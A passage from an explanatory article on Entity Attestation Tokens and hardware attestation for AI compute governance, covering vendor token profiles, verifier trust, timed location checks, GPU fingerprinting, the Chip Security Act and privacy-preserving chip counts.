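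The sample token in that draft has an overall status of "affirming", and so does its TDX part. Yet the TDX part also lists the platform's security level as "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories. The values are only illustrative, but the format evidently permits this combination, and a relying party that checked only the status would not see that the platform was out of date.

*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) covers evidence from devices such as GPUs and network cards that a confidential virtual machine takes under its control. Poirier and Fossati work at Linaro, and Birkholz works at the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. The profile works with processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. It also covers older devices that can't sign anything. For these it requires little more than a vendor number and a device number, which prove nothing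 about the firmware. The format in the Microsoft and NVIDIA draft can carry one of these tokens as the evidence for a device.

The Open Compute Project is an industry group for data center hardware. Under its *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, an individual device, such as an accelerator or a hard drive, signs an EAT itself, so the raw evidence would already be in the standard format. Only four claims are mandatory: the nonce, the debug status, the profile identifier and the measurements. The UEID is optional, so an inspector who wants to keep a register of chips would have to ask for it specifically.

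Intel also has a profile for the tokens that Intel Trust Authority issues. It lists claims for Intel's TEEs and for TPMs but none for GPUs, which Intel documents separately. By default, Intel issues a token even if the evidence fails one or more of the customer's policies, and lists the failed policies in the token, so having a token does not prove that the evidence passed.

These documents differ considerably in status. An Internet-Draft is a working document, not a standard, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

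| Profile | What the token is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Evidence from a whole server | Individual Internet-Draft, first version, meant to become a standard; expires 5 March 2027 |
| Kostal and colleagues | Result for a virtual machine with GPUs | Individual Internet-Draft, informational; expires 20 January 2027 |
| Poirier and colleagues | Mainly evidence from assigned devices | Individual Internet-Draft, informational; expires 25 December 2026 |
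| Open Compute Project | Evidence from one device | Version 1.0 of an industry specification |
| Intel | Result from Intel's service | Intel's own profile, version 1.0.1, based on a draft of RFC 9711 |

### Does the verifier deserve trust?

NVIDIA's and Intel's services check the evidence and give the customer a signed summary. In *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft's Azure Research, call the customer's trust in such a service a major concern. The service is one more party that can make a mistake or be hacked, and a customer who sees only the token can't audit its work. Some services, including NVIDIA's, run inside a TEE, but to benefit from that, the customer has to verify the service's own attestation, which is the kind of work the customer wanted to hand over.

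Trusting NVIDIA's verifier adds little to the trust that anyone who relies on an NVIDIA GPU already places in NVIDIA to have built it properly, since a dishonest NVIDIA could cheat without the service. The paper considers this argument and answers that a global service can't easily enforce the rules of each customer and each cloud, and that it adds delays and a single point of failure. Intel's documentation supports the last point: if NVIDIA's service is down, Intel Trust Authority returns an error and no token.

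Their alternative builds the verifier into DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A name server inside a TEE checks a machine's evidence before registering the machine under a name, and it records all evidence and policies in a public log that nobody can rewrite. A false approval would then leave a trace for auditors. The server can also issue EATs to software that expects them. Getting a token took under 78 milliseconds locally and 160 milliseconds remotely. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues say this was much faster than any public service they tested, but they give no figures for those services. Their sample AI service ran on an AMD processor without a GPU, so the timings don't show how the system would handle GPU evidence.

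A simpler option is for the customer to run the verifier. NVIDIA supplies software for this that produces the same version 3 claims as its cloud service, and Intel Trust Authority can also use a local verifier for GPUs. A local verifier doesn't need to call NVIDIA's verification service, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and the current status of NVIDIA's certificates. The certificate status is hard to do without because the GPU's certificate in Intel's sample expires in the year 9999, which leaves revocation as the only practical way to stop trusting a GPU whose key has leaked.

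Local verification also helps only the party that runs it. If a data center's owner runs the verifier and sends the result to an inspector, the inspector is no better off than with the cloud service, and probably worse off. The inspector needs the raw evidence and a verifier that the inspector controls.

Such a verifier needs code for every vendor's format, which is a lot to maintain, and a bug in one vendor's code can compromise the checks for all of them. TrustMee, a prototype by researchers at Aalto University, Ericsson and Ghent University, avoids this by having the evidence include or identify the program that checks it. The verifier runs that program in a sandbox, where it can't access the verifier's signing key or other vendors' programs.

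Because the party being checked supplies the program that checks it, the verifier computes the program's hash itself, records any signature on it, and puts both into the result, which is again an EAT. A policy can then accept only programs with an approved hash or from an approved signer. The verifier must choose that policy independently of anything the program reports, because otherwise a malicious program could falsely identify itself as Intel's and be judged under Intel's rules.

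Sandboxing adds little time to the check. For AMD's evidence, the sandboxed check took 3.67 times as long as the ordinary one. When the verifier supplied the cryptographic functions, it took 1.47 times as long, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. For Intel's TDX and SGX (an older kind of TEE), the sandboxed check was slightly faster than the one the open-source verifier Trustee normally uses, mainly because the researchers used a different library.

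TrustMee has programs for AMD's and Intel's processors and for two software schemes, but none yet for NVIDIA's GPUs. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that an approved program with a mistake in it will still produce false claims about its own platform. They leave open how a verifier should decide which signers to approve. If the only program for a GPU came from its manufacturer, an inspector could at least examine the code and pin one version of it, which a remote service doesn't allow.

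## What could a token prove to someone governing AI compute?

Some proposals for governing AI chips name the Entity Attestation Token, while others call for attestation without choosing a format. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) surveys 84 standards that might help outsiders check what happens in an AI data center. It classes 17 of them as attestation protocols and rates 94% of those as highly relevant. RFC 9711 is one of them, and the paper suggests that EAT and the RATS architecture could support attestation across different vendors' hardware.

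These ratings deserve some caution. Ruiloba Portilla used Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to find the standards, and AI tools to sort and rate them. Although a human checked the output, many comments in the final list are next to the wrong standard. For example, SPDM, the protocol NVIDIA's GPUs use for their signed reports, has the comment "Core VM isolation tech", which would suit AMD's SEV-SNP much better.

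The survey's claim about GPUs is also too strong. It describes GPU attestation mechanisms as absent and counts only 12 of the 84 standards (14%) as applicable to GPUs. But it puts another 47, including SPDM and RFC 9711, in a separate category for standards not tied to any type of accelerator, and NVIDIA's service already uses SPDM and RFC 9711 together. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, had also pointed out that GPUs can prove to third parties that they are genuine and up to date. The gap is narrower than the survey suggests. Each vendor still has its own attestation system, and none of the 84 standards covers tamper-evident logs of what a server did.

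Aarne wants to extend attestation from single devices to whole data centers, and to combine it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Aarne argues that governments can't mandate such checks or make agreements about them without precise standards. Neither Aarne's talk nor *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) mentions EAT, RATS or RFC 9711. *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for hardware that could verify AI workloads, but a token format isn't one of them. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) does build directly on RFC 9711.

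### Which chip is this?

A valid token with a UEID is good evidence of which chip answered, as long as the attestation key never left that chip.

The regulator also needs a register that links each UEID to an owner. Keeping one is hard because chip designers often don't sell directly to the companies that use the chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that server makers, distributors and resellers may all handle a chip first. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times.

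### Does it run approved firmware?

Tokens are most useful here, but the regulator has to decide what "approved" means. In NVIDIA's service, it means a version that NVIDIA published. A regulator could forbid one of those versions and detect it by reading the version claims, but would need to examine the code to judge whether a version is safe.

A token would be more useful if the chip's firmware itself enforced a rule. Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep the chip running. A token showing that a chip runs this firmware would then also show that the chip needs this authorisation. For this to work, the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. It must also reject older versions, or the owner could go back to one without the rule.

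### Where is it?

A location claim in a token is only as good as the way the device finds its position. A timed challenge gives better evidence, because it relies on physics rather than on the device's own report. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal travels entirely by fibre. The larger limit is safer because a radio link can be faster than fibre. If the server is in Singapore, even the 1,500 km limit rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away.

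An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away, so a smuggler can't use delay to fake a nearby location. A slow network also adds delay, which can prevent an honest owner from proving where a chip is.

The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If a chip took 200 milliseconds to produce a full attestation report, the distance limit would be 30,000 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. A verifier could subtract a known signing time, or ask for a quick signature on the nonce alone and request the full token separately. RFC 9711 covers neither the timing nor the servers, so a location check would need its own protocol around the token.

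With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and keep only the area where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this method to test the region that a cloud provider claims for a GPU. If the servers' own positions are recorded correctly, a claimed location outside the overlap must be false. One of 169 probes returned a round trip of under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered location. The method discards such outliers by finding the location that fits the most measurements.

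CSET compared five categories of location check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and timed challenges. Only physical inspections and timed challenges met all four of its criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed challenges. CSET still recommends inspections for following up leads, and it wants a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It also warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention in the debate.

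According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as software for customers to monitor their chips across data centers, and it could indicate which country each chip is in. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the software, and that it can track processors for US government audits.

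### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such diversion easier to detect. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

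The bill isn't law yet. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce could choose among several options, including on-site audits, timed signals and company attestations. Here, "attestation" means a company's written statement, which doesn't require a chip to sign anything, so a law that accepts company attestations might not lead to any use of EATs. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also notes that the bill's audits are "periodic" rather than random,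 which could give an owner time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

### What did it compute?

NVIDIA's GPU claims don't describe the workload, so a regulator who wants to know what a chip computed needs evidence from elsewhere. A draft by Messous, who works at Huawei, proposes one way to put such evidence in a token. It defines claims about AI agents, including which model an agent uses and what data the model was trained on. The draft expired on 27 August 2026, and its sections on security and privacy were empty.

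In the draft, the hardware's root of trust measures the TEE or operating system, which then measures the model's files and settings. This way the agent doesn't vouch for its own model. Messous describes the claims as measurable and verifiable, but a TEE that loads a finished model can measure only some of them:

| Claim | Content | What would have to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| `ai-model-hash` | Hash of the model's weights and architecture | The TEE that loads the model |
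| `input-policy-digest` | Hash of the rules for the model's inputs | The TEE that loads the rules |
| `training-data-id` | Name of the training dataset | The system that trained the model |
| `dp-epsilon` | Strength of the privacy protection used in training | The system that trained the model |
| `data-retention-policy` | For example "none" or "24h" | Something that checks how the running software stores data |

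Unless the training system also produced attested records, `training-data-id` is only the operator's signed statement. The model hash also has limited value by itself. It changes if the developer adjusts a single weight, so a regulator would need an up-to-date list of approved hashes. An agent that uses a model through another company's cloud service may not have access to the weights. In that case, under the draft, the verifier matches the model's identifier against an endorsement from the provider.

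None of these claims gives the amount of computation, which the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations depends on. If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a 90-day training run that reaches the threshold needs about 1,300 chips. A regulator would have to add up the chips' operations and know that all the chips were used in the same run.

The flexHEG proposal is meant to make this possible. A *guarantee processor* would monitor each accelerator's workload and check it against agreed rules, and a *secure enclosure* would protect the accelerator and the guarantee processor from tampering. Guarantee processors could also communicate with one another, which is necessary for counting operations across a cluster. This new hardware would do the measuring, and a token could carry the result.

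Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add flexHEG to their chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, but they wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They therefore also consider retrofits, such as replacing an accelerator's network card with one that includes a guarantee processor.

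Another approach, which Ruiloba Portilla describes, needs no new hardware on the main servers. The operator logs all work and commits to the log cryptographically, so that later changes would show. A separate group of servers with TEEs then reruns a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the checker reruns *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

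If 1% of the operator's logged records are false, rerunning the work in 300 randomly chosen records gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 3%, so this method could easily miss a small but important violation. It also can't detect work that the operator never logged. Tokens could show that the checking servers ran the agreed code, but Ruiloba Portilla found no standard for the sampling or the log format.

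### Are any chips missing?

A regulator can get tokens only from chips that respond. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 chips to companies in one country, and 9,700 of the chips return valid tokens. The regulator now has a list of 300 chips to investigate. Some may be broken or in storage, and others may have been smuggled. The list helps the regulator decide where to send inspectors, which is also how CSET thinks location checks would help.

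The bigger problem is chips that were never on the list, such as those from a manufacturer outside the agreement. Finding them requires evidence from sources other than the chips themselves. In a review of proposals for verifying AI treaties, Ruiloba Portilla lists inspections, satellite images, financial audits and whistleblower programs. Another proposal is to follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but this is difficult for chips already in use. Each method has gaps. Inspectors, for example, may not find a well-hidden data center.

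### Can the owner defeat the hardware?

An owner with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat its protections and obtain the attestation key. Tee and Happel point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing features aren't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. This weakness matters more for a treaty than for an ordinary cloud contract, because a government could have the money and the motive to attempt such an attack.

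One response is to make tampering visible. Petrie and Aarne argue that, for checking past behaviour, an enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. Someone still has to inspect the enclosures, in person or through cameras. Preventing future violations is harder, because the enclosure would need to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker got through.

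Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. In their test, different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it is the fingerprint. The manufacturer or regulator records each chip's fingerprints before sale. The fingerprint also depends on a random seed, and the checker uses a new one each time, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

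Tee and Happel tested this on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. One run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was always right. But 24 chips is a small sample, and they haven't yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips heat up, restart or move.

Speed is a more serious problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the calculation 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide moving the chip more than 4,300 km. Tee and Happel also haven't ruled out that someone could simulate a chip's fingerprint without having the chip. For now, fingerprints look more promising as a second check on a chip's identity than as a replacement for the key.

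Another defence is to check tokens against independent evidence, such as network traffic, power use and interviews with staff. An owner who had forged tokens would have to fake that evidence too. But a treaty partner making these checks would find the other evidence less precise than tokens. Ruiloba Portilla notes that estimates of computation from power use have such wide margins of error that they are useful mainly for detecting large violations.

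### Who controls the keys?

Even if nobody breaks into the chip, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, which decides which keys to endorse and which firmware to list as acceptable. The US government may be comfortable trusting an American company when it enforces its own export rules. Under a treaty, China would have much less reason to trust NVIDIA, and the US would have the same problem with Huawei. Running a local verifier doesn't solve this, because it still relies on the manufacturer's keys and reference values.

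Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source guarantee processor that outsiders can audit and that accepts updates only if enough of the agreed parties approve them. This would prevent one company or government from changing the rules alone. The parties would still have to make sure that the manufactured chips match the published design, so inspections and supply-chain checks remain important.

### What does the owner have to reveal?

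A permanent identifier such as the UEID also creates a privacy problem. Anyone who collects tokens over time can tell when the same chip appears again. With enough tokens, they could estimate how many accelerators a company has and see when it adds more. Companies might want to keep this from competitors, and governments from other governments.

Aarne's case for verifiable data centers therefore depends on limited disclosure. For example, an AI developer might prove that a model has a certain general architecture without revealing its weights. Ruiloba Portilla describes a similar method for server records, in which agreed software inside a TEE reads the confidential records and releases only a total, with an attestation that the TEE ran that software.

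The same method could work for a chip count. If the regulator received tokens with no identifiers, an owner could count one chip twice. But software in a TEE could read the UEIDs, remove duplicates, and report only that 9,700 different chips had passed. The regulator could then check the total without seeing a list of the owner's chips, although investigating the missing 300 would require their identifiers.
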